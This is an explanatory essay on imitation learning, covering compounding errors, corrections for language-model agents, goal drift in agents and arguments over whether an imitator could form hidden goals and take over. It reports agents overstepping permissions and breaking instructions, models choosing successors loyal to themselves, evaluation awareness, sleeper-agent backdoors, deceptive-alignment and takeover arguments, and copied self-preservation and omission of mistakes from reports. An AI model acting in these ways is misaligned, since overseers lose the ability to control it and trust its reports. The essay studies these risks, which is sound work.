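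Rajaraman and colleagues did find other tasks in which the growth is unavoidable. They considered operators who always take the same action in the same situation, and models that have no information about situations missing from their data. If there are S situations and the model is trained on N demonstrations, every learning method has an expected loss of at least about ST²/N on some tasks. Questioning the operator during training doesn't remove the T², so in the worst case DAgger can't improve on cloning. In a situation that never came up in training, the model has no information about what the operator would do or where each action would lead.

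When the researchers gave the model a complete description of how the task responds to each action, they could reduce the losses by a factor of at least √T, because the model could then work out which actions would keep it near the operator's usual path. Suc and Bratko had found something similar in practice when they learned the operator's path and the machine's response separately.

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the idea that cloning errors generally grow with the square of the task's length. A longer task gives errors more time to build up, but each demonstration also gives the model more to learn from. If the model uses one policy for every step, what it learns at one step improves its choices at all the others. With n demonstrations of T steps each, it has nT examples, so its error rate ε might fall to about c/(nT), where c depends on how complicated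 the possible policies are. Substituting this for ε in T²ε gives cT/n, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

The actual proof covers whole demonstrations and uses the logarithmic error that developers normally use for cloning. These errors add up over a demonstration, so a model with a low total gives a high probability to the operator's full sequence of actions. Errors can build on each other only after the clone first departs from what the operator would do, and a low total limits the chance of that happening anywhere in the task.

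The result requires that the operator always does the same thing in the same situation, that the model can represent her policy exactly, and that the same policy applies at every step. In Rajaraman and colleagues' worst cases, the right action in a situation can change from one step to the next, so what the model learns about step 3 doesn't help at step 4. Foster, Block and Misra prove that, under their own assumptions, questioning the operator can't in general improve on cloning, even in fairly easy environments. In their experiments, which included Atari video games, the clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

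They allow that the operator's corrections may help a lot in particular problems, because their comparison covers only what a method can guarantee without knowing anything more about the possible policies. A claims handler who decides similar requests differently doesn't meet their conditions, and their guarantee is weaker for such an operator.

The argument also changes when actions are quantities, such as a steering angle, instead of choices from a list. A clone will nearly always get an exact number slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that without further access to the expert or the environment, these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the system tends to damp disturbances. Refund decisions are mostly choices from a list, so this affects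 a robot or a self-driving car more than the shop.

People also act on things that no log contains. The handler may remember a phone call from last week, and a model without access to that call can't represent her policy, however many records it gets. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that such missing information can matter more than compounding errors. Robots trained by cloning often plan a short series of movements and carry out half a second or more of it without using new observations. Many researchers thought this helped by limiting compounding errors, since a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong.

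Zeng and colleagues trained robots on demonstrations from two kinds of expert. One kind used only the current camera view, and the other also relied on what had happened earlier. The robots could see only the last two frames. Those that copied the first kind of expert generally did best when they looked again after every movement, while those that copied the second kind did better when they acted for longer without looking. On a task of attaching a table leg, measures against compounding errors, including a version of DAgger, made much less difference than the type of expert. Once the robots could see enough of the past, acting for longer without looking stopped helping.

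An earlier study of compounding errors found that acting without looking still helped on one tool-hanging task, even when the demonstrator relied only on the current view. Zeng and colleagues suspect this was because there was little training data or the demonstrator often failed. Giving a clone more history also brings back the risk of causal confusion. Still, before a shop pays its handler for several rounds of corrections, it should probably check whether the log contains what she knew when she made her decisions.

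### How software agents get lost

Before each action in a long task, a language-model agent reads the record of everything it has done so far. A mistake therefore changes both the files the agent is working on and the history it reads. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far models trained to copy a stronger model drift from it as they work. They ran the stronger model and two models trained to copy it 50 times each on ten software bugs. They converted the history at each point into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the copies' histories with the stronger model's. The gap shrank a little over roughly the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30 and then kept growing.

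Their remedy adapts DAgger. The clone starts work on a bug, and at a randomly chosen turn, up to the thirtieth, the stronger model takes over and finishes the job. In one example, the clone spent 29 turns failing to find the source of a bug before the stronger model found and fixed it. The researchers kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the clone on the stronger model's part.

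The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. Compared with ordinary cloning, the corrections improved the success rate by a relative 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger model fixed 39.0% of the bugs after training on 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary demonstrations, 4.6 percentage points more than after training on 2,000 ordinary demonstrations alone. Adding about a thousand more ordinary demonstrations raised this to 40.0%.

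When the training also included the clone's own part of each run, nearly all of the gain disappeared, and the larger model fixed 31.8% of the bugs, compared with 31.2% before the extra training. Training on runs that the clone had completed alone made the model worse, even though the researchers had kept only the successful ones. In some of these runs, the clone read the same files over and over before passing the tests, and training reinforced the habit. A shop that retrains its refund model on every request that closed without a complaint could have the same problem, because the handler might not accept every step that led to a good outcome.

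He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, looked more closely at where agents go wrong, using a simulated household in which an agent types commands to do chores such as heating an egg. A program with full knowledge of the household can calculate the shortest way to finish from any point, so the researchers could identify every action that made the remaining job longer or impossible, which they called a pivotal mistake. Across three models, 59% of failed attempts contained at least one pivotal mistake. The first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of the 30 allowed, and the agents then spent another 18 to 21 turns without recovering.

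The researchers replayed 72 of one model's failures from the point of the first pivotal mistake. When they changed nothing, the agent succeeded 8% of the time. Replacing the mistake with the right action raised this to 59%, while correcting a later action raised it only to 17%. When they left the mistake in place but gave the agent the right action for just the next two turns, it succeeded 58% of the time.

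Most of these mistakes were therefore easy to repair for anyone who knew how, so u in the DAgger result was usually small. The agent still behaved much like the clone that never recovers, because it almost never tried the action that would have corrected the mistake. A small u means that the operator could recover after a mistake, but the model has to learn how to do that from her separately.

The usual way to train an agent on its own attempts is to have a better-informed copy of the model score each word. This reduced failures from 79% to 56% of tasks, but failures that followed a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The agent learned to avoid the particular wrong action but still gave the right one a probability below 1%.

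In PivotOPD, a method from He and colleagues, a larger model reviews each finished attempt and gives a better action for the turns where the agent seems to have gone wrong. It also gives the right actions for the one or two turns after each mistake, and the agent trains on both, together with reinforcement learning. After training, the agent recovered from the 72 mistakes about nine times as often as before. On SWE-bench Verified, the method raised another model's success rate by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the usual training. The larger model had to estimate where the pivotal mistakes were. In the household tasks, at least one of its estimates was within a turn of a real pivotal mistake in about 78% of failed attempts.

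The "expert" in both studies is another AI model, which can correct thousands of attempts without tiring or becoming inconsistent. Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts only as a possible extension. The larger model's corrections show what that model would do, so a shop that used them would be keeping its refund system to the larger model's standard rather than the handler's. The handler could still use the idea to decide where her corrections would help most. She could find the first bad turn in a failed case and write down the next two or three actions she would take from there, without reviewing every step.

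### Drift within one long task

An agent can also move away from its instructions during a single task while its parameters stay the same, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it by having language models act as portfolio managers at a fictional investment firm. The instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over the simulated quarters, the models received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but none directly told them to switch.

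Each agent's drift score was the drop in the share of its available money that it put into suitable stocks under this pressure. An agent that put in 80% without the pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a reminder that the stated goal was their only one greatly reduced the drift.

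The reminder worked less well when the agents had to switch goals. In another test, the agents were instructed to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, stayed close to its instructions even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The agents were worse at selling stocks they should no longer have held than at choosing new ones. A refund model with the same weakness might apply a new rule to new requests but leave last week's wrong decisions in place.

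Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because so much text had piled up after the original instructions. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and the agents generally drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings and kept the rest of the conversation, the agents drifted more as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

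If they are right, a long history of the model's own decisions affects it somewhat as a new set of demonstrations would. A run of refusals could then lead to more refusals, even in a refund model that never learned from the handler's records to repeat its last decision.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, they hardly drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to its instructions within ten steps. The others often invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable stocks.

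They also changed the instructions partway through, telling an agent that had spent 15 steps maximising profits to minimise emissions instead. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3, an open model, consistently kept maximising profits. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched. A shop that changes its refund limit while an agent is working through a long queue might therefore do better to restart the agent with an empty history. These results come from ten runs per model in an artificial setting, and a smaller test in a simulated emergency room suggests the effect depends heavily on the environment.

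The direction of the pressure also affects how much a model drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke rules in their instructions when comments in their environment appealed to a value such as security or privacy. More steps also made the drift worse, though less consistently. A refund model generally inclined to be kind may be easier to persuade to ignore the handler's receipt rule than to refuse honest customers.

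Such drift seems to recur on the same tasks rather than occur at random. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stayed within their permissions, and ran each task four times. When an agent overstepped its permissions at least once on a task, it did so in about 83–86% of the runs on average. The simple formula for compounding errors misses this pattern because it treats each step as a fresh 1% risk. Running the refund model twice on a difficult case and comparing the answers would therefore miss many of these errors.

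Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, but *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real coding sessions, recorded with their users' consent, and had models continue from different points in them. Even leading models could depart from their usual manner as an assistant after reading a long session. The operator may or may not mind this change in how a model presents itself, and it doesn't show that the code got worse.

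A developer can ask an agent to plan first and check its work at the end. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agent may not follow its plan reliably, and a final check may find the problem only after most of the work is done. The paper's alternative is a second agent, trained to watch the first and step in while it works. This is hard to do well because goal drift builds up from actions that each look plausible at the time. A supervisor that sees only the latest refund letter may find nothing wrong, even if the handler would have settled the complaint five letters earlier.

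## Could a copy of a person come to pursue goals of its own?

The mistakes described so far happen when a model learns the wrong rule or faces an unfamiliar situation. Some AI safety researchers have a more serious worry, that a model trained only to imitate people might develop a goal of its own and work towards it, perhaps while still looking like a good copy. In the worst case, it would take control of the world and cause human extinction.

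Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a copy of a person is very unlikely to come to pursue goals of its own. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. A model that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and training pushes it towards good imitation. They therefore think anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction has to show, step by step, how its training could go so wrong.

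One objection is that nobody knows how people would behave with that much power, because nobody has had it. Some people would surely use it to rule over everyone else, but Cohen and Hutter's argument requires only that few people would want everyone dead. The copy would also have to gain the power first, and it has no example of a person doing that.

A low training error doesn't prove their point by itself. Suppose the refund model always gives a probability of one in a million to some drastic action that the handler would never take. This raises its average error by about one millionth, which no test on her old records would detect. But one strange action wouldn't put the model in charge, because taking control would require a long series of well-chosen actions. If it took twenty, and each happened as an independent slip with a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of all twenty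 would be one in 10^60, so something inside the model would have to plan them together.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments, most of which are about where such a planner could come from. The arguments first appeared in blog posts, a tweet, a work of fiction and a long technical paper. Cohen and Hutter rewrote them as numbered steps and filled in gaps. The steps below are shortened versions of theirs.

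### Is perfect planning easier to learn than human planning?

David Krueger set out one of the arguments in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a model that imitates them well should learn something like planning, but probably not exactly the planning that people do. Krueger's example is a person who plans only a certain distance ahead, or who wants only a limited amount of something. A model might learn to plan in the same way but without the limit. In Cohen and Hutter's version, the argument goes like this:

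1. Achieving a goal in the best possible way is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would.
2. At some point, an imitator will probably find that "the best possible way to achieve this goal" is the simplest description of some recorded human actions.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will then pursue the goal in the best possible way, and not as a human would.
4. The best possible way usually involves taking control of humanity and directing all available resources towards the goal.

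Cohen and Hutter reply that no human action on record fits that description. People agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, but nobody takes over the world to make sure that it comes out well. They think the argument confuses ordinary competence, which is similar enough to the recorded behaviour for an imitator to learn, with a dangerous kind that is nothing like it.

A few recorded actions might still happen to be the best possible ones, but the model has to account for all the records. A preference for simple explanations favors "she acts like a person" over the more complicated "she acts like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in these three".

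The claims handler's records show why this reply is convincing. Suppose the model started to predict her actions as if she would do anything to stop fraud. It would then predict that she investigates every customer, works through every lunch break and tries to get into the couriers' computer systems. She does none of these things in 40,000 demonstrations, so the model would make large errors and training would correct them.

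The reply is less convincing for a planner that differs from her only slightly. If all her cases close within two weeks, a model that plans two weeks ahead and one that plans a year ahead might make the same decisions in every record, which would make them as hard to tell apart as the rules about the receipt and the clock. The difference might appear only when the model could refuse an honest customer now to discourage other claims for the rest of the year. The handler wouldn't accept that refusal, even though it is far less serious than an AI taking over the world.

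Training adjusts a single network little by little, rather than listing complete explanations and crossing out the ones that fail, so the network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits on how people plan. This would matter if the shop put a half-trained model to work. During cloning itself, nobody carries out the model's predictions, because the training program only compares them with what the handler did.

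Krueger is uncertain how much the problem matters, and concedes in the post that mistakes in imitating a person "may be relatively harmless" and that developers might be able to prevent this sort of planning by restricting the kinds of model they train.

### Would a planner inside the copy act on its plans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, made a related argument in 2023:

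1. If an imitator can simulate people working out how to achieve their ends, then the ability to do that kind of reasoning exists somewhere inside it.
2. The part that does this reasoning will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, so it will do that.

Cohen and Hutter again reply, in part, that people reason fairly lazily, and that a model needs only this kind of reasoning to predict them. They also see a more basic mistake in the argument. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what each action does, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to get computers manufactured, and the possible actions are keystrokes that send emails and make payments. The routine can work out the right keystrokes, but no factory will build anything unless something sends the emails.

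Inside an imitator, the routine's plan is just a set of values in the computer's memory, which the rest of the model uses to predict what a person will do. The plan would carry itself out only if its actions were changes to those values. People don't plan in terms of such changes, so a model imitating them doesn't need to either.

An agent at work is a harder case because the shop's software carries out the model's predictions. If the model predicts that the handler would email the courier, the software sends the email. But the email is still a step in the handler's plan, which doesn't involve seizing power.

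The remaining danger is that somebody else's plan shapes the copy's output. To understand a dishonest customer's letter, the model may have to work out what the customer is planning, and only its training keeps that plan from influencing its own actions. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers can make a model behave like the wrong sort of character. GPT-4o, the main model in those experiments, wasn't a pure imitator, and none of the models came close to carrying out a plan for world domination. But a copy could switch to the wrong character without a hidden planner of its own.

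Cohen and Hutter also answer a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky. He argued that a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, so it contains a part whose goal is accurate prediction, and that this part might seize the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's choices have only ever affected one short calculation, so there is no reason for it to learn that they could affect anything else.

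Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that intelligent beings in some hypothetical other world might produce data that looks just like ours, so that a predictor comes to treat them as the likely source of its data. They could then insert harmful "mistakes" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that the same explanation without the beings is simpler and fits the data equally well. Christiano thinks only that the argument might be correct for the systems people will actually build.

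The last of these shorter arguments comes from a story by Gwern Branwen. In it, an imitator starts to believe that it is a character in a story about a superintelligent AI, and does what that character would do next. Cohen and Hutter consider this unlikely unless someone deliberately starts such a story in the prompt, since people produced the text the imitator learned from. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover in fiction but doesn't know how to carry one out.

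Later experiments cast some doubt on the first half of that reply. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch to predict text, then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the model was designing its own successor and could make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

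| Training text | Bad choices, main questions | Bad choices, questions with no matching added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. The ordinary prompt "You are an AI assistant" was evidently enough to make the models draw on their training text about AIs. Cohen and Hutter's other point still holds, because picking the worse of two written options takes none of the skill needed for a takeover. But the result matters to a shop that tells its refund model it is an AI. In situations that the handler's records don't cover, the model may act like the AIs described in training text that she didn't write.

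### Could the copy hide its goal until training ends?

The best-known of the six arguments adapts an idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues. Training searches for parameters that give a low error. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that the trained model may itself search for good answers by planning, because this can work better than memorising an answer for every situation. The model then has its own objective, which has to match the training objective only on the training data.

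The lecture notes compare this with evolution, which selected people for having more offspring. People ended up with objectives such as pleasure, love and curiosity. These led to more offspring in the environment where humans evolved, but people now use contraception.

Hubinger and colleagues call a model deceptively aligned if its objective differs from the training objective, but it knows enough about training to look better suited than it really is. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for an imitator:

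1. Training could produce a network that simulates what a person might do and outputs the matching probabilities.
2. It could instead produce a network whose output is controlled by a subagent, meaning a part of the network that has a goal and chooses actions to achieve it.
3. The subagent correctly believes that it is in a program on Earth, that training will change its parameters if it imitates badly, and that its choices will affect the world once training is over.
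4. It therefore imitates people well during training, so that its parameters stay the same.
5. After training, it takes control of humanity to achieve its goal.
6. Both networks match the records equally well, so training might produce either one.

Cohen and Hutter first object that the examples in the original paper all concern reinforcement learning, so they don't automatically apply to imitation. By contrast, *Deep Learning for Physicists* says that planning inside a model can arise from any training of this kind, including next-word prediction. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a good copy of a person who plans must also plan. The important disagreement is over whether an imitator would also acquire a hidden goal that extends beyond its training.

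Cohen and Hutter doubt that a subagent would form the necessary beliefs. During training, the network calculates a prediction, then the training program adjusts the network's parameters. A subagent would exist only because it helped with these predictions, so it would need to understand only how its choices affect the current calculation, and it would never see them affect anything else. It would also have no particular reason to regard the network after the next adjustment as "itself", or to care what happened to that network.

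A language model's training data includes a lot about how companies train and release AI systems. Cohen and Hutter reply that knowing about the world isn't the same as treating one's own choices as causes of events in it. Some AI systems do seem to apply such knowledge to themselves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. But leading models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so this evidence doesn't show that imitation alone would produce the same beliefs.

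Cohen and Hutter also reply that the subagent couldn't protect itself from training. Suppose one part of the refund model calculates a probability of 0.8 that the handler would approve a request. While the subagent is pretending to be a good copy, it only has to let that answer through, which Cohen and Hutter remark a rock could do.

The training program keeps adjusting every parameter, including the subagent's own, in whatever direction reduces the error. The subagent's only safe choice is to let the answer through, so it can't control the many separate adjustments that follow. Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace it with a fixed "yes" and use its parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions.

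The argument is harder to make if the subagent shares its parameters with the part that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and musicians. If its training continues with pictures alone, it gradually gets worse at recognising musicians. They expect a subagent that does nothing useful to deteriorate similarly, but admit that this is "not a knockdown argument" and depends on how the network is built.

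The experimental evidence is mixed. De la Fuente and Conmy found that harmless, unrelated fine-tuning could erase good behaviour a model had learned earlier, which fits the idea that unused behaviour fades. But *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models, called "sleeper agents", to behave helpfully until a particular trigger appeared and then to write code that attackers could exploit. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and sometimes made it harder to detect.

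The experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive a good deal of training that never triggers it. It doesn't show that imitation would create such a behaviour, because the researchers planted this one on purpose. Cohen and Hutter's doubts about how a subagent would get its beliefs therefore seem more persuasive than their claim that training would gradually remove it. If a refund model acquired a hidden fault, training it on more of the handler's good records might not remove the fault.

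Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, have since tried to put a limit on the probability of a hidden planner. Their design is for a model that estimates whether statements are true, and doesn't imitate people. Nothing in its training may depend on what its answers lead to in the world. They prove, under certain assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous model ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous models among all those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would encourage that.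 They haven't measured either number for a real system.

### A harmless copy can still have unwelcome goals

Cohen and Hutter's paper is about extinction, so its argument doesn't rule out lesser failures, such as a refund model that refuses everyone on Friday afternoons. The argument also assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate people well. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano uses the example of a robot that can't stack blocks as fast as a person to show how a copy that can't match the person may reproduce mainly the person's failures.

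A very good copy has a different problem, which is that it can also copy goals the person's employer doesn't share. Bengio and colleagues write that training a model to imitate human writing "plausibly leads to imitating human drives", giving self-preservation as an example. The claims handler may want to avoid blame and keep her job. If she tends to leave her own mistakes out of her weekly report, an accurate copy will do the same. The shop might think the model had developed a goal of its own, when it had copied one of hers.

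The paper also excludes models trained by reinforcement learning to be as capable as possible over the long term, which Cohen and Hutter regard as a serious danger. That rules out most of the models a shop could buy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive model. If the shop fine-tunes one of them on the handler's records, the finished system won't be a pure imitator, even though the shop trained it only to imitate. To stay within Cohen and Hutter's argument, the shop would have to start with a model trained only to predict text.

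### A frozen copy of someone who keeps learning

A pure imitator may not stay useful for long, even if it is safe, as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). People go on learning for years, and new knowledge changes how they understand everything that comes after it, but a language model's parameters usually stop changing once its training ends.

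Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns to play a video game, starting with random moves and improving over a million rounds by adjusting its parameters. A second network is trained on the whole process to predict the program's moves. The developer then freezes this network and lets it play alone. To keep improving as the program would have, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes without changing its own parameters. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice, although an imitator with unlimited computing power could do it by working out the program's learning method and running it.

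Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an introductory topic in mathematics. But he doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learns well enough to follow him into a field that is missing from its training data.

If Byrnes is right, the only practical way to get the results of long learning is to run a learning process that keeps changing the model's parameters. That process needs an objective, and if the objective is anything other than matching a person, such as keeping complaints low, Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer applies. The shop would have to either accept a copy that falls behind or use one that it can't defend as a pure imitator.

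Some commenters on Byrnes's post think a frozen model could learn more than this by writing notes to itself. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training text, then gives the trained model linear algebra textbooks to read. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on them. Each time it produces a word, it has to make sense of the books and its own notes from scratch in a fixed number of steps, and the notes would be as hard for it to understand as the books.

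One commenter replied that the model might learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that an idea that took a long time to work out would be quick to understand later. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. The research that leading AI models now do can't settle the question either, because those models have also been trained with reinforcement learning.

Other defenders of imitation accept that the parameters must keep changing, but argue that a model could imitate the way a person learns. Suppose the shop has records from the handler's first two years, including her training, a wave of fraud in her ninth month and her stricter decisions afterwards. The developer gives the model everything she saw in the first nine months, lets it update its own parameters, and tests how well it predicts her decisions in the tenth. The developer then adjusts how the model learns until its decisions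 change when hers did. The objective throughout is to match her, so Cohen and Hutter's reasoning might still apply.

The proposal is coherent, but it needs a learning method powerful enough to do what she does. Imitation would only help to select or adjust one. Byrnes notes that searching through learning methods takes so much computation that developers generally use it to tune only a few settings. One handler's two years would also give only one example of how a person learns this job. The shop would probably need records from many handlers, who may have learned different lessons from the same fraud.

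A less ambitious option is to keep collecting demonstrations. The shop could retrain the model on the handler's latest decisions, or have it defer to her when it is unsure, as the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) does. The model would still learn only by imitation. The handler would work out how to respond to a new kind of fraud, provided she still handled enough claims to come across it.

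## What changes when the model becomes better than the operator?

A refund model might do better than the claims handler whose work it was trained on because it makes fewer careless mistakes. In that case, she would probably accept most of what it does. It might also do better because the shop trained it further to raise a score and it found methods she never used. She might welcome those methods or be appalled by them.

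### Copies without the slips

Researchers noticed early on that a clone sometimes outperforms the person it copied, which they called the clean-up effect. Bain and Sammut note that Michie and two colleagues observed it in 1990, and the smooth-flying autopilots of 1992 were another example. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes a clone of a crane operator that did better than its trainer. A clone of a scheduler at a telephone factory did at least as well as the scheduler in tests on 25 simulated shifts.

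The effect comes from how the learning program treats rare records. A pilot who gets distracted and then overcorrects leaves a few odd entries in the log. The program builds a branching set of rules, some of which cover only those entries, and then prunes the branches that are based on too few records. For the flight clones, the researchers pruned more and more until the autopilot could no longer fly, and kept the simplest rules that still worked. This pruning removed most of the slips.

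Bratko (1997) reports in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that researchers saw the effect in every kind of task they tried, but only occasionally. The crane clone, like the flight clones, was brittle and could not cope with much variation in its starting position or with disturbances along the way. Pruning may have made this worse, because the records of someone correcting a slip also show how to recover from one.

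A successful clone may also work very differently from its operator. Bratko describes a student who learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart and then cloned his own skill. The clone balanced the pole well, but it reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as he did, and its movements looked more like those of a standard engineering controller. These frequent reversals are harmless in simulation but might wear out the motor on a real machine, and a developer who checked only whether the pole stayed up would miss them.

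The refund model removes the handler's inconsistency in much the same way when the software always takes the likelier action. The handler approved eighty of the hundred requests like the kettle one, and the model approves them all. If her twenty refusals were slips, the model is now right more often than she is. But if she refused those requests because of something missing from the model's data, such as a phone call, always taking the likelier action removes her judgement as well as her mistakes.

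### How weaker players can train a stronger one

Records from several people allow a larger gain, because different people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three handlers share the refund work equally. Asha always decides requests about electrical goods correctly, but she guesses on clothes and furniture and is right half the time. Ben is equally reliable only on clothes, and Carla only on furniture, and both guess on the rest. If the three kinds of request are equally common, each handler gets two-thirds of them right.

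The developer pools the three handlers' records and trains one clone. When a request about a kettle deserves approval, Asha always approves it and the other two approve it half the time, so the clone learns to assign approval a probability of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.67. If the software picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities, the clone is right on two-thirds of requests, the same as each handler. If the software always takes the likelier action, the clone is right every time, on all three kinds of goods. This is in effect a vote among the handlers, and because the two who are guessing favor neither action, the one who knows decides the result.

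Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that this works in general for experts who complement each other in this way. They also prove that if each teacher is equally likely to handle any case, a clone that picks actions in proportion to their likelihood can't beat its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of theirs. To do better, the software has to pick the likelier actions more often than that. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At 1 the software picks in proportion, and near zero it almost always takes the likeliest action.

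The researchers tested the idea on chess, using a database of about a billion games that people played online. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers never showed the models a board or told them the rules or the players' ratings.

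With the temperature close to zero, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder at an important moment, and that they don't all blunder at the same moment.

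The third model didn't surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stronger players were too similar, and those players' choices did vary less in common positions. In their explanation, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a better player who makes random errors. They also say that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, only that it can remove errors.

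A vote can't remove an error that the voters share. Suppose all three handlers wrongly refuse nine in ten customers who have a bank statement instead of a receipt. A clone that picks each action as often as the handlers do makes the right decision for one in ten of these customers. Always taking the likelier action removed the handlers' individual slips, but here it makes the clone refuse every customer with a bank statement.

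If the records come from one handler, all her consistent habits work like shared errors. The model can average out a refusal she made because she misread a date, but not refusals she makes every Friday afternoon.

### When skill doesn't fit the people around it

A model that improves only by removing its teachers' slips is still limited to what they collectively knew. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, as its results in games show. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. As the program improves, so does its opponent. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play has produced superhuman players of Go, chess and several other games without any human data.

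A Go program can beat people even if its style looks strange to them, because it doesn't need their cooperation. The board game Diplomacy is a better guide to what can go wrong in most jobs, which involve working with others.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player usually needs an ally's help to take territory, and the help counts only if the two sets of orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to guess what an ally will do.

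*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where nobody needs an ally, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the full seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another, so an agent as good as the rest would score about 14.3%, or one-seventh.

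| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did very well when it was in the majority and slightly worse than average when it joined agents that had learned from people. It wasn't simply a weak player, since it scored 22.8% among copies of DipNet, an older and weaker imitator of human play. Even two versions of DORA, trained the same way from different random starting points, did badly when they played together. An earlier self-play agent, from 2019, had also become stronger among agents like itself and weaker among imitators of people, according to *Mastering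 the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022).

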